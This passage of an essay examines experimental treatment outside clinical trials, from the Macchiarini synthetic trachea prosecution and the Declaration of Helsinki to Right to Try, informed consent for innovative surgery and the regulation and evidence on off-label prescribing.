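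The court accepted that Macchiarini hoped to cure his patients, but it found criminal intent because he knew that the method could injure them and was indifferent to whether it did. It cited his experience, his personal interest in the transplants, the lack of any earlier test and his misleading statements about the evidence. He also had plenty of time to weigh the risks and consider other treatments.

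Macchiarini denied wrongdoing and asked why he alone had to answer for operations in which others had taken part, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Prison sentence for surgeon who transplanted experimental tracheas*. Both courts had found that he was the driving force and that neither his colleagues' involvement nor the hospital's general responsibility excused him. This is a good reason to convict him, but it doesn't explain why the institutions' own failures had so few legal consequences. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 30 October 2023.

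### Changes in Sweden

The judgment itself may be the most important legal change. Wahlberg reports that many Swedish doctors had believed there was an unregulated grey zone between care and research, where they could try unproven treatments on patients close to death. Both courts said that "vital indication" is not a legal concept. A treatment must meet the standard for care or have the permits for research, unless an exception such as necessity applies. The Court of Appeal left very little room for the necessity exception.

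The hospital set up a task force on the border between care and research, created a channel for whistle-blowers, and began work with the institute on guidelines for untried methods. Region Stockholm's inquiry recommended that the hospital regularly review the evidence and analyse the risks before introducing a new method, and leave individual doctors as little room as possible to start one without external review. The institute tightened its checks on job applicants, its rules on outside work and its procedure for suspected misconduct, according to Nordic Life Science's *KI responds to the Heckscher report on Macchiarini*. In 2015 a vice-chancellor could clear one of his own researchers of misconduct, but by 2023 a national board was deciding such cases.

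### A loophole, or broken rules?

One explanation is the Belmont Report's boundary between research and practice. Swedish rules had a similar boundary, with ethics boards reviewing research and doctors largely supervising care. The hospital used Belmont's reasoning to defend the operation, arguing that it was practice because the surgeon meant to help a patient. The report itself cannot have created a loophole in Sweden, because it has no legal force there.

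This defence is weak even on Belmont's terms. Macchiarini had no animal results for his method to support a reasonable expectation of success, and the team published the first case as a proof of concept, which suggests an element of research. The transplant was also radically new. The boundary between practice and research best excuses the first operation, if one trusts the surgeon's account of his purpose, but is a much weaker excuse for the second, when the team was plainly repeating a method. Heckscher and colleagues likewise held that the institute should have ensured the permits were in place once it was obvious that more transplants would follow.

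The other explanation, that the rules were clear and people broke them, fits most of the evidence. The team lacked permits for the drugs and the implant, and the *Lancet* paper claimed an ethical approval that nobody had given. Asplund blamed a lack of respect for rules and, in Umeå University's *Lacking respect of rules behind Macchiarini case*, warned that such a case "can not only happen again, but it will".

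However, some of the rules were less clear than others. In 2017 the prosecutors wrote that "science and proven experience" is an ambiguous standard, that no treatment can meet the "proven experience" half on first use, and that an untried method may be easier to defend when a patient has little time left. Two courts then disagreed about whether the first two operations were lawful. The duty to seek permits was clear, but the exception for desperate patients was not, and the hospital relied on that exception without asking anyone outside whether it applied. Broken rules therefore explain the lack of review better than the unclear boundary between practice and research does, though that boundary helps explain why so many colleagues did not object.

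A formal study alone would not have protected the patients. Macchiarini's operations in Krasnodar were officially research, and by 2016 every synthetic trachea he was known to have implanted, there or elsewhere, had needed replacing or its recipient had died. The procedure needed to be tested on animals first, and a competent ethics board would probably have told him so.

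## What do later codes and laws allow outside a trial?

Karolinska University Hospital defended the synthetic trachea transplants as compassionate use for patients with no other treatment left. Professional codes, and increasingly laws, give doctors some room to try unproven treatments on such patients. They differ on what doctors should do for later patients, such as recording and sharing the results and having the treatment properly studied.

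### Two versions of the Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as a statement of research ethics and has revised it many times. Under the last paragraph of the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2013), a doctor "may use" an unproven treatment on an individual patient if no proven one exists or the known ones have failed. The doctor must seek expert advice, get consent from the patient or a legal representative, and judge that the treatment offers hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering.

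The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) no longer includes the words "may use" in its paragraph on unproven treatments. The drafters removed them because doctors had cited them during the COVID-19 pandemic as a right to use treatments already proven ineffective. The new paragraph applies when approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient can't join a trial. The doctor must still seek expert advice, weigh the risks and benefits, and obtain consent. She must also avoid compromising clinical trials and never use an unproven treatment to get around the protections for research participants.

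Both versions recommend that the treatment afterwards become the object of research into its safety and efficacy ("should"), but they require the doctor to record what she learns ("must"). The 2013 version also called for doctors to make new information public where appropriate. The 2024 version calls for them to share data "when appropriate" but doesn't specify with whom, which is slightly worse for later patients.

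This call for research is broader than the Belmont Report's because it covers any unproven treatment, not only radically new ones. Its word "subsequently" sets no deadline, whereas the Belmont Report asks for research at an early stage. Neither version of the paragraph requires a committee's approval, and a doctor who has sought expert advice may ignore it. The phrase "approved options" fits surgery badly because no regulator approves operations. It presumably means accepted options.

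### Stem cells

In its *Guidelines for the Clinical Translation of Stem Cells* (2008), the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional association, distinguished the sale of unproven cell treatments by clinics directly to patients from legitimate attempts at innovation outside a trial. It has since narrowed what it accepts as legitimate innovation, partly to make it harder for clinics to present their products that way, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) releases new guidelines*.

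ISSCR's *Clinical Translation of Stem Cell-based Interventions* now describes such innovation as rarely justifiable. A doctor may offer it to a very small number of patients, and only in three forms: off-label use of an authorized therapy, an unproven treatment under an expanded-access programme, or minimally processed cells that serve the same function in the patient as they did where they came from. The doctor must explain in a written plan why the treatment has a reasonable chance of success. Both experts with no stake in the procedure and an independent oversight body must approve the plan. The patient must be ineligible for any existing stem-cell trial for the condition. The hospital's leaders must support the attempt and accept responsibility for it, and arrangements must be in place to cover the cost of any injury.

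The doctor also commits to measuring outcomes systematically, reporting failures as well as successes, and starting a formal trial in a timely manner after a very small number of patients. This is probably the clearest version so far of the commissioners' sentence on radically new procedures. It specifies a rough number of patients and a reviewer, both of which the Belmont Report left out.

The society agrees with the Belmont Report that innovative care is not in itself research. But it asks doctors to use their experience with each patient to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Under the Belmont Report, doctors who followed these guidelines would therefore usually need IRB review anyway. The society seems to accept this, since it expects academic hospitals to send the plan through their normal review of human research.

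The synthetic trachea, which Macchiarini's team seeded with bone-marrow stem cells, would not have met these conditions because it lacked animal evidence and independent approval. However, the guidelines are professional advice, so a clinic that ignores them faces no penalty unless a regulator or licensing board acts.

### The Right to Try Act

In the United States, supporters of wider access argued that the FDA kept promising drugs from dying patients. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs the FDA has not approved. Campaigners then turned to legislation, and 41 states had passed right-to-try laws by the time Congress passed a federal one in 2018.

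The federal Right to Try Act, which covers drugs but not operations, applies to patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and can't take part in a trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the drug must have completed a phase I trial and still be in active development, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use or put its trials on hold. A drug can therefore qualify before anyone has good evidence that it works. The patient must give written informed consent, but neither the FDA nor an IRB has to approve the treatment.

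FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) sets out what a company must report each year, including the number of doses supplied, the number of patients treated, what the drug was for and any serious adverse events. But the proposed version of the rule didn't require the company to look for those events, according to Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*.

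The public sees much less, because FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts drugs and not patients. It counted 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The Right to Try Act lets the agency use patients' outcomes in reviewing a drug only if they are critical to determining its safety or the company asks it to. By the agency's count, neither had happened for any of the 21 drugs.

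*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), a FactCheck.org article, found no evidence for President Trump's repeated claim that the law saved thousands of lives. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of only a handful of reported cases. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who had supported the law, now thinks it has failed in practice.

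The FDA rarely blocked access to unapproved treatments. From fiscal year 2019 through 2023, it approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests to treat a single patient under expanded access, the route that the first pig-kidney patients used. Right to Try might have helped with the other 158. The FDA also responded quickly. In 2016 an FDA official told a Senate committee that the agency usually granted emergency requests immediately by telephone and handled the others in a median of four days. Drug companies refuse patients far more often than the FDA does, and neither expanded access nor Right to Try requires a company to supply a treatment.

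Companies also have reasons to prefer expanded access. The FDA has confidential safety data from other trials and can ask for changes to a treatment plan that might otherwise repeat others' mistakes. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46 percent had tried to use expanded access and 14 percent had tried to use Right to Try. Singer and some critics of the Right to Try law agree that the campaign for it may have helped patients indirectly, by making expanded access better known. Singer also credits the campaign with pushing the FDA to simplify the application form.

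### Britain's bills and newer American state laws

British campaigners blamed the fear of lawsuits. Maurice Saatchi, an advertising executive and member of the House of Lords whose wife had died of cancer, introduced a Medical Innovation Bill. Under the bill, a doctor would not have been negligent for departing from accepted treatment if she had decided responsibly, which included consulting another qualified doctor. Robertson's proposal on the burden of proof would have moved the law in the opposite direction. Opponents, including many doctors and medical research organizations, replied that English law already protected responsible innovators and that the bill would mainly help reckless ones.

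Saatchi's bill passed the Lords in January 2015 but failed in the Commons. Chris Heaton-Harris, an MP, then proposed a similar one that added a database of innovative treatments. Parliament removed the clauses on negligence, so the Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016 covers only the database. The Act lets a minister set up the database by regulation but doesn't require it. The regulations would also set what doctors record and who may see it. It is a pity that the best idea in the two bills is optional, because a database that included failures would have been useful to later patients.

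Some American states have since gone further than Congress. In 2025 Montana created a licence for clinics that offer drugs which have completed only phase I trials, and their patients don't have to be dying. Florida allowed doctors to give certain stem-cell treatments without FDA approval for orthopaedic problems, wounds and pain. The doctor must tell the patient in writing that the FDA has not approved the treatment and get signed consent. Federal drug law still applies in both states.

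These laws are hard to defend with the argument for Right to Try, because someone with a sore knee can usually wait for a trial. They also permit something close to the trade in unproven cell treatments that the ISSCR condemns. The society warns that such sales leave fewer patients for credible studies, as happened with high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer. Florida's notice that a treatment is unapproved may help a patient decide, but it doesn't produce evidence about whether the treatment works.

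### A treatment made for one child

For some patients, no trial is possible because nobody else needs the same drug. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver uses to clear ammonia from the blood. Doctors in Philadelphia and their collaborators designed a gene-editing treatment for his particular mutation in about six months. The FDA allowed it under single-patient expanded access, and he had his first dose in February 2025. That spring, his doctors reported that he could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines. They didn't biopsy his liver to confirm the edit because it would have been too risky.

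In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025, two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, described the "plausible mechanism pathway", a route to market for treatments like this. The developers must know the specific molecular cause of the disease, aim the treatment at it, and know how the disease usually progresses without treatment. They must also have evidence that the treatment reached its target and that patients improved. If several patients in a row do well on different bespoke versions, the agency can move towards approving the product. The company must then keep collecting data on lasting benefit, unintended edits and children's development.

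The children in such a series may have different mutations, but their treatments share most of their parts, so each patient provides some evidence about the next one's treatment. The weakness is the lack of a control group. The course of the disease without treatment can substitute for one if untreated children reliably get worse, but not if the disease fluctuates, as angina does.

### Who collects the results

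| Text | Must somebody collect data? | Who sees them? | Formal study afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 2013 | Yes | The public, where appropriate | Recommended |
| Helsinki, 2024 | Yes | Not specified | Recommended |
| ISSCR guidelines | Yes, systematically | Other scientists | Expected after a very small number of patients |
| US expanded access, single patient | Yes, including a summary of results | The FDA | Not required |
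| Right to Try Act | Only basic figures and serious adverse events | The FDA; the public gets a count of drugs | Not required, but the drug must be in development |
| British Act of 2016 | Only if a minister makes regulations | Left to those regulations | Not required |
| FDA route for bespoke therapies | Yes, before and after approval | The FDA | The series of patients takes the place of an ordinary trial |

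The first three rows are professional codes, so "must" there is a matter of ethics rather than law.

### What the patient must be told

All these texts depend on consent, but most give little detail about what the patient has to know. Surgery has the fewest rules. Outside a trial, American surgeons generally have no specific legal duty to tell a patient that an operation is new, which is the disclosure Robertson had asked for. A North Carolina court did find such a duty in 1984, in the case of a man who lost his leg after surgeons blocked a damaged artery with a steel coil without telling him how little they knew about the risks. A later court declined to follow that reading of the state's law. In a 1997 case in Washington state, a surgeon didn't tell his patient that he had learned keyhole gallbladder removal in a two-day class and practised it on three pigs. The court held that he did not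 have to disclose his inexperience.

Char, Hills and colleagues (2013) describe these cases in *Informed consent for innovative surgery* and test the assumption behind the last one. They surveyed 85 San Francisco surgeons and 383 patients who were attending their first check-up after an operation at one of three clinics in the city. Both groups imagined a patient who needed part of the liver removed by standard open surgery, a fairly new keyhole method or an even newer robotic one. For each method, respondents rated 16 kinds of information on a six-point scale, where the top score meant that a patient could not decide without that information. The table shows how many gave the top score to selected items for the robotic operation.

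| Information | Patients | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is the surgeon's first time | 78% | 64% |
| That some risks may be unknown | 75% | 78% |
| The surgeon's own results | 67% | 44% |
| Whether the procedure is new or standard | 63% | 65% |
| Technical details | 57% | 20% |
| Whether the surgeon plans to publish an article about it | 24% | 8% |

Surgeons and patients agreed about novelty and unknown risks. They disagreed most about technical details and about the surgeon's own record, which surgeons may be reluctant to discuss.

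For standard surgery, 79 percent of patients said they had to know whether it was the surgeon's first time, nearly the same share as for the robotic operation. A rule that required extra disclosure only for innovative procedures would therefore miss what these patients most wanted to know. The Macquarie checklist fits their concerns better because it covers a surgeon's first attempt.

Char and colleagues note that the case was hypothetical and that only 14 percent of the patients knew they had had innovative surgery. Most of the patients were women, and most were college-educated. Many items got high scores, and people who say they couldn't decide without a fact might still make the same decision once they knew it. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that a reasonable patient wouldn't care whether her surgeon had practised only on pigs.

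Surgeons do not always give patients this information, even when they believe patients should have it. *What Are Patients Told About Innovative Surgical Procedures?* reports on 37 consultations about seven new procedures, recorded in Britain between 2019 and 2021. All the surgeons interviewed beforehand believed that patients should know a procedure was new. In the consultations, ten patients were told this explicitly, seven were told that the evidence was limited, and 13 were told that the outcomes were uncertain. All 37 were told about the benefits. In 19 consultations the surgeon presented the procedure as advanced or as the future, and in six the surgeon said there was no additional risk.

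None of the 37 patients turned the new procedure down, and many of those interviewed later thought it was more established than it was. Five of the seven teams had approval from a hospital committee, though one got it only after starting, and a sixth was running an approved study. Approval therefore doesn't guarantee that patients understand what they are agreeing to. Unclear definitions are part of the problem. *Discussing surgical innovation with patients*, based on interviews with 26 surgeons and 16 people who oversee them in English hospitals, found that uncertainty about what counted as innovation affected whether patients heard about the new parts of an operation.

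### The dying patient and the next one

A dying patient can reasonably say that the risk is his to take, and that he shouldn't have to spend his last months providing data for other people's benefit. Later patients can reply that if nobody learns from his treatment, they will face the same choice with no more information than he had. Many of them will be dying too, and that knowledge would help them choose well.

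The two claims conflict less often than campaigners on either side suggest. Recording what happens to a patient and reporting it, including a bad result, usually burdens him very little. The claims do conflict when a trial could assign him to a treatment he doesn't want, or when his getting the drug elsewhere makes the trial harder to complete. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki and the ISSCR guidelines favour later patients in such cases, because they allow innovation only for someone who can't join a trial. Neither makes an exception for a patient who could join but dreads the control group. Chalmers would have approved of this, unlike someone who puts the individual's choice first.

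For patients who can't join a trial, expanded access comes closest to satisfying both claims. It is quick and almost always granted, and the FDA learns what happened, though the public often doesn't unless the doctors publish. The ISSCR guidelines do more for later patients, but two rounds of approval could take longer than a very sick patient has. The route for bespoke therapies could satisfy both claims if the FDA enforces the follow-up, which will be hardest once a product is on sale. The requirements in the 2024 declaration are roughly right, but it relies on doctors to enforce them on themselves.

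The Right to Try Act protects dying patients poorly and produces almost no information for later ones. It removes review by the FDA, the reviewer that knows most about the drug. In return, the patient gets only permission to ask the company for the drug, and the company can still refuse.

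## Who answers for off-label use?

The Right to Try Act covers only drugs that the FDA has not approved for any use. Once the agency has approved a drug for one purpose, an American doctor can usually prescribe it for another without asking anyone's permission. This is off-label use, which means giving an approved drug or device for a purpose, at a dose or to a group of patients that the approval does not cover. Robert Levine counted it as a form of innovation in 1975, but much of it is now so routine that neither doctor nor patient thinks of it as new.

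The FDA approves products for particular uses because the evidence concerns those uses. A manufacturer might test a drug in adults with one disease, at one dose, for twelve weeks. In patients with another disease, the drug may do no good and still cause the same side effects. Children may break it down at a different rate, and an adult who takes it for two years may suffer harm that would not appear within twelve weeks.

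FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) gives the example of doctors who used to prescribe rhythm drugs for minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, believing this would help patients live longer. The US National Institutes of Health tested that belief in a controlled trial. The drugs treated the irregular beats, but mortality was about two and a half times as high among the patients who took them.

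### What the law asks of manufacturer and doctor

American law holds the manufacturer responsible for its claims about a product and the doctor responsible for how she uses it. Before selling a drug for a given use, the manufacturer must show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective for that use. The doctor may then prescribe it as she sees fit, subject to malpractice law and her state's licensing rules.

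In 1997, Congress wrote doctors' freedom to use devices off-label into statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the federal food and drug law may "limit or interfere with the authority of a health care practitioner" to use any legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The section preserves the FDA's power to restrict a device's sale, distribution and labelling, as well as any existing ban on promoting unapproved uses. It does not mention drugs, but the FDA and the courts have long taken the same view of them.

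The freedom to use drugs and devices off-label has limits. Congress has prohibited off-label use of human growth hormone, for example. In 2020 the FDA banned electric shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression, but left similar devices legal for other purposes. A federal appeals court struck down the ban the next year because it interfered with the practice of medicine. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2022) discusses the case. At the end of 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to ban a device for a particular use.

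The law restricts manufacturers less directly, because no statute expressly forbids them to promote a drug off-label. It does forbid selling a "misbranded" drug, such as one whose label lacks adequate directions for its intended use, and the FDA can infer the intended use from what the company says. A sales representative who recommends an unapproved use may therefore be providing evidence of a crime, although a professor can make the same recommendation at a conference without that risk.

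### Xyrem, from the factory to the patient

Xyrem is a powerful sedative whose active ingredient, GHB, is notorious as a date-rape drug. In July 2002 the FDA approved it for people with narcolepsy who have cataplexy, a sudden weakness or paralysis of the muscles. The agency required its most serious type of warning on the label, which stated that nobody had established the drug's safety or effectiveness in patients under 16. Only one pharmacy, in Missouri, could distribute it.

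Xyrem's manufacturer, Orphan Medical, hired Alfred Caronia as a sales representative in March 2005 and based his pay on his sales. Under company rules, he had to forward questions about off-label use to head office instead of answering them. But the company also paid a doctor, Peter Gleason, to speak to other doctors about the drug, and allowed him to answer such questions. That October, Caronia met a doctor who was secretly recording him for the government. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Caronia*, he agreed that Xyrem could be used for muscle disorders, chronic pain and daytime fatigue, and called it "a very safe drug". He also advised the doctor on which diagnosis codes to enter for insurance.

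Suppose a doctor had then prescribed Xyrem for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. The table shows what each party owed the patient.

| Party | For the approved use | For fibromyalgia |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Judge the trials, set the warnings and restrict distribution | Nothing unless the company applied for approval, though it could act against promotion |
| Orphan Medical | Prove safety and effectiveness, and keep the label accurate | Not promote the use; no general duty to study it |
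| The prescribing doctor | Prescribe competently and obtain consent | The same, but with no FDA review of the evidence to rely on |
| An IRB | Nothing | Nothing, unless the doctor was also doing research |

In the last column, only the doctor has a positive duty to consider whether the drug will help. She has less information than the company and less expertise in judging trials than the FDA.

The case also shows that a drug's label can lag behind the evidence. The charges against Caronia listed excessive daytime sleepiness among the unapproved uses he had promoted in October and early November 2005. The FDA approved Xyrem for excessive daytime sleepiness in narcolepsy that same November. Jazz Pharmaceuticals, which had bought Orphan, later ran trials of the drug for fibromyalgia and applied for approval, but the FDA turned it down in 2010.

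### Can a company tell the truth about an unapproved use?

Orphan and Gleason pleaded guilty to misbranding charges. Caronia went to trial, and a jury convicted him of conspiracy to introduce a misbranded drug. He received a year's probation and 100 hours of community service. He appealed, arguing that the government had punished him for speech, and in December 2012 two of the three appeals judges agreed.

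The majority applied a standard test for restrictions on commercial speech. If the speech is truthful and concerns something lawful, the government must have a substantial interest in restricting it, and the restriction must directly serve that interest and go no further than necessary. The judges accepted that drug safety is a substantial interest. But because doctors may prescribe off-label anyway, the judges thought silencing manufacturers did little to protect patients and could keep useful information from doctors.

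They also listed less restrictive alternatives. The government could require stronger disclaimers, sort off-label uses into safety tiers, make manufacturers list every use they intend when they first apply for approval, cap the number of off-label prescriptions, or prohibit especially worrying uses. Some of these would leave speech unrestricted but restrict doctors far more than existing rules. A cap, for example, could prevent a doctor from giving a patient the best available drug because other doctors had already prescribed it too often.

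Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, in an opinion that the Federal Bar Association (2013) analysed. She thought Caronia's words were merely evidence of what the company intended the drug for, and that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using speech as evidence. She also warned that companies free to promote unapproved uses would have little reason to seek approval for them. This seems the stronger argument on policy grounds. If one approval let a company advertise a drug for everything, it would run trials for the use that was easiest to prove and sell the drug for the most profitable ones.

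The ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. The lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2012) pointed out that the court had overturned one man's conviction and not ordered the FDA or the Department of Justice to do anything. The majority assumed that Caronia's statements were not false or misleading and left open whether prosecutors may use promotion as evidence of intent. In *United States v. Facteau* (2023), another appeals court allowed such evidence and upheld the convictions of two executives whose company had sold a sinus device for an unapproved use.

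The FDA's 2025 guidance tries to give companies a safe way to tell doctors about unapproved uses. A company may send journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbook chapters, and may add its own presentation. The underlying studies have to be scientifically sound. Randomized, double-blind trials are the most rigorous, but studies without a control group can also qualify. The company should state that the FDA hasn't approved the use and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness. It should also disclose relevant serious risks, payments to the authors, and sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion. It should keep this material apart from its advertising by using separate web pages and emails and, ideally, a separate part of its conference booth.

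If a company does all this, the FDA won't treat the communication by itself as proof that the company intends the unapproved use. A company also doesn't break the law merely by knowing that doctors prescribe its drug off-label. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the changes from the 2023 draft as incremental. In March 2026, the FDA's website still marked the guidance "not for current implementation", pending a decision by the White House budget office on the guidance's paperwork requirements.

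The guidance should improve what doctors hear about studies that already exist. It does nothing to make companies run new ones.

### Europe and China

The European Union divides responsibility in much the same way. Regulators authorize a medicine for stated uses, advertising must agree with the authorized product information, and each country decides what its doctors may prescribe. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that European law did not stop Italy from paying for the cancer drug Avastin to be used off-label for an eye disease, even though more expensive drugs were authorized for that disease.

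France has gone further by giving a public body the task of judging off-label uses without waiting for the manufacturer to apply. From 2012 its medicines regulator could issue a temporary recommendation for such a use and require the manufacturer to collect data on the patients. A similar scheme replaced this one in 2021.

European regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects. *Off-Label Medication* cites 820 serious events linked to off-label use in the EU's database between 2001 and 2004, 130 of them fatal. We can't calculate the risk from these numbers without knowing how many patients took drugs off-label.

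China's 2021 Physician Law allows doctors to prescribe off-label only when no better treatment exists, there is good medical evidence for the use, and the patient gives explicit consent. It also requires hospitals to have a system for checking prescriptions. It is hard to tell how well this works. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* gathered 28 articles, only four of which dealt with internal review. Among the studies that counted prescriptions, the off-label share ranged from under 3 percent to 62 percent.

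### How common it is, and how well supported

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford produced the best-known American figures in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006). They used a 2001 national survey to see which diagnoses doctors had prescribed 160 common drugs for, and classified each combination of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or none. About 21 percent of use was off-label, or roughly 150 million instances that year, as HealthDay's *Off-Label Prescribing Common in Doctors' Offices* reported. Of this off-label use, 73 percent had little or no scientific support, which amounts to about 15 percent of all use of these drugs.

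Off-label use and the evidence for it vary widely by drug class. According to a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, heart drugs and anticonvulsants were each used off-label 46 percent of the time. Psychiatric drugs had the weakest evidence, with strong support for only 4 percent of their off-label use. Diabetes drugs were the only class in which supported off-label use was more common than unsupported off-label use.

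A newer American estimate is slightly higher. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, published in 2025, classifies 25 percent of prescription uses from 2016 to 2021 as off-label, even with a broad definition of approved use. People who took drugs off-label or against a warning were in worse health and used more medical care. The study was cross-sectional, so it can't show whether the drugs made them ill or whether sicker people are more likely to run out of approved options.

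Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, came closer to measuring harm. They followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec who had received 151,305 new prescriptions. The clinics' electronic records made the study possible. Doctors don't usually have to record why they prescribe a drug, but doctors at these clinics had to enter the reason for every new prescription, the reason for stopping or changing it, and the nature of any adverse event, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*.

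In this study, 11.8 percent of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81 percent of those lacked strong evidence. Pharmacy Magazine's *Off-label drug use increases adverse reaction risk* reports that patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on drugs prescribed off-label, compared with 12.5 on drugs prescribed for approved uses. After adjustment for other differences between patients, the rate was 44 percent higher for off-label use overall and 54 percent higher for off-label use without strong evidence. Off-label use with strong evidence carried about the same risk as approved use.

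The absolute difference is small, since an extra 7.2 events per 10,000 person-months means one more adverse event for about every 116 years of treatment. Adjustment may also have missed some differences between the groups, and the study didn't measure benefits, so a drug with more side effects could still have been the right choice. But the contrast between supported and unsupported uses suggests that the evidence for a use is a better guide to its safety than the label is.

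The evidence in children is less clear. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* followed 230 patients at an Italian children's hospital, most of them with epilepsy or a psychiatric illness. Adverse reactions occurred with 13.0 percent of off-label prescriptions and 13.4 percent of on-label ones. Children who took two or three off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction, but they may have been sicker, and taking several drugs is risky in itself. In the Quebec study, patients on eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those on one or two, according to McGill University's *Beware off-label prescription drug use*.

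### Why the studies don't get done

A manufacturer often has little to gain from testing an off-label use that already brings in sales. A trial is expensive. If it succeeds, the company may advertise the use, but if it fails, the company may lose some of those sales. Once the patent has expired, competitors share any benefit. Companies do sometimes take the risk, as Jazz did when it tested Xyrem for fibromyalgia, but Xyrem was an expensive drug with no competing version on the market.

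The prescribing doctor has neither the money nor enough patients to run a trial, and she may not realize there is a question to study. American Medical News (2009) reported on a national survey in which doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time. The majority in *Caronia* relied on doctors to weigh a drug's approval status along with other information, but many evidently don't know the drug's status.

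No committee is likely to notice either. An off-label prescription meant to help one patient is practice, so it doesn't go to an IRB. A hospital's drug committee may control which drugs the pharmacy stocks, but it has no authority over a private office. Insurers come closest to reviewing the decision. Medicare's drug plans, for example, cover an off-label use only if a recognized reference work supports it. But they review claims to decide payment and usually see only the diagnosis the doctor reports, which is why Caronia's advice about codes mattered.

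The diet-drug combination fen-phen shows how much harm can go unnoticed. The FDA had approved fenfluramine and phentermine separately, for short-term use against obesity. In 1992 a study of 121 patients reported good results with the two together, and doctors then began prescribing the combination for months at a time. Nobody had applied for approval of the combination. Phentermine was an old drug that several companies sold, so none of them had much reason to pay for a trial. By 1996 American doctors were writing more than 18 million prescriptions a year for the two drugs. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic and a hospital in Fargo, North Dakota, reported unusual heart-valve disease in 24 women who had taken the combination. The manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine that September at the FDA's request.

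Each party could say that it had left the question to another. The FDA had judged each drug for the use in its application, the companies had no approval to defend for the combination, and each doctor was prescribing what her colleagues prescribed. Clinicians who happened to notice a pattern raised the alarm.

### Proposals for grading and oversight

Emily Largent, Franklin Miller and Steven Pearson proposed in 2009 that doctors grade off-label uses by how certain it is that patients will benefit on balance. A "supported" use has good evidence, a "suppositional" use has some evidence but not enough for confidence, and an "investigational" use has very little. The less certain the benefit, the more the doctor should explain to the patient, and the stronger the case for moving the use into a formal study. They called for extra scrutiny when the drug or the off-label use is new, when the drug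 has known serious side effects, or when it is very expensive.

This is more useful than a rule based on the label, because it places few demands on a doctor who prescribes a well-tested drug in a well-tested way. It would have drawn attention to Xyrem for fibromyalgia in 2005, when the drug was dangerous and fairly new, and the use was new too. Fen-phen is a harder case because doctors didn't yet know that it damaged heart valves, and by 1996 the use was no longer new. The small study behind that use might have put it in the middle grade, which would have required doctors to tell patients how thin the evidence was but might not have led to a trial.

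Someone also has to assign the grades. If doctors grade their own prescriptions, the scheme depends on the people who misjudged the approval status of drugs about half the time. Rebecca Dresser and Joel Frader, also writing in 2009, called for closer oversight by both the medical profession and the government. Specialist societies can grade common uses and publish the results, but only the government can require companies to study a use or make doctors record their reasons for prescribing, as Quebec's system did.

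Researchers could not study every unsupported use, so they would have to choose which to study first. *Prioritizing Future Research on Off-Label Prescribing* (Walton, Schumock and colleagues, 2008) ranked drugs by how much inadequately supported off-label use they had, how safe they were, and their cost and market prospects. The antipsychotic quetiapine came first. A list like this could help a public funder choose what to study, as the National Institutes of Health did with its trial of heart-rhythm drugs, which answered a question that years of prescribing had not.

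### When off-label use is the standard of care

Doctors who object to tighter control reply that off-label use is often the best treatment available. The FDA has said that off-label use may be a medically recognized standard of care. Dresser and Frader agree that cancer doctors, paediatricians and obstetricians could not work without it. Companies have traditionally tested drugs in adults, so a doctor who refused to prescribe off-label would have to leave many sick children untreated. For a rare disease, a company may never find enough patients or revenue to justify applying for approval, even if the drug works well.

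This is a decisive objection to banning off-label use or sending every off-label prescription to a committee, but a weaker one to collecting evidence. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* notes that several paediatric guidelines recommend drugs for unapproved uses without stating that the uses are unapproved. A doctor who follows such a guideline may be giving good care, but neither she nor the child's parents will know that nobody has submitted evidence for that use to a regulator. The article also cites a review that found no good evidence on whether off-label use makes adverse reactions in children more likely.

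Experience with children's drugs also shows that incentives can work. Since 1997 American law has offered six months of extra market protection to companies that do paediatric studies the FDA requests, and many companies have accepted. The first studies may find that the customary dose was wrong, which helps children far more than continuing to rely on custom. For rare diseases, as for rare operations, a registry is more realistic than a trial.

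### Innovation or custom?

An off-label use is innovative practice only if it departs from what other doctors do. A doctor who gives a child a drug that every paediatrician uses for the same condition is following custom, even if the FDA never approved it for children. By contrast, the first doctors to prescribe Xyrem for fibromyalgia were engaged in innovative practice.

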